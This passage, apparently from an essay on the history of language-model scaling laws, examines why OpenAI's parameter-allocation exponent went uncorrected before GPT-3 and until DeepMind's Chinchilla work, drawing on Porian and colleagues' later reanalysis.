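Porian and colleagues knew they were trying to explain a fall in the exponent from 0.73 or 0.88 to about 0.50. A researcher in 2020 who corrected the compute count and the warmup would have reached 0.60, with no obvious reason to keep looking. The exponent matters a great deal for a large model. OpenAI's rule puts the best model for one petaflop/s-day at 1.3 billion parameters. Starting from there, an exponent of 0.73 gives over 500 billion parameters for GPT-3's budget, 0.60 gives about 180 billion, and 0.50 gives about 80 billion. A partial correction could therefore have convinced OpenAI that it had chosen almost exactly the right size for GPT-3.

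Porian and colleagues also relied on Chinchilla's finding when they tuned their optimizer settings, because they trained each model at its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. This could have biased their result towards that ratio, so they used their records to estimate the exponent they would have found with the best settings for every ratio. It moved by less than 0.032, and away from OpenAI's value. Their conclusion is sound, but a team in 2020 would not have known the ratio and would have had to tune at several, which takes more compute and time.

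Finding the error before GPT-3 was therefore possible but unlikely. The GPT-3 paper came out only four months after the scaling laws paper, and OpenAI must have chosen the model's size well before then. Its researchers had two methods that agreed and a line that fitted their data closely. The best reason to doubt the rule was that it conflicted with their own data law, but they had another explanation for the conflict.

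### The two years before Chinchilla

After May 2020, laboratories had more time to check the allocation, and a growing number had an interest in the answer. One likely reason nobody published a correction until March 2022 is that none of the largest dense models had trained on more than about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues list LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, as having trained on only 168 billion. Comparing the published models therefore could not show how much a large model would gain from training on far more text.

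Each laboratory also saw its new model beat older ones. Gopher did better than GPT-3 on many tests, and nothing in its scores showed that a model a quarter of its size could do better still. The supply of text may also have discouraged laboratories from looking for the error. The best split of GPT-3's compute between model size and training data needs about a trillion tokens, and OpenAI's filtered portion of Common Crawl held about 400 billion. Testing the allocation rule with small models required no additional text, but using the result in a large run would have meant collecting and cleaning much more.

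These reasons make the delay understandable, but none of them prevented a small experiment. Any laboratory planning a model of this size could have afforded one, and the possible savings grew as models became larger.

After DeepMind showed that the rule was wrong, researchers took another two years to explain why. Porian and colleagues knew of no explanation published before 2024 other than the one based on learning-rate decay. But finding the error didn't require an explanation, since Hoffmann and colleagues found it without diagnosing OpenAI's experiment. They did so by training larger models, counting the last layer's compute and planning the length of each run in advance.
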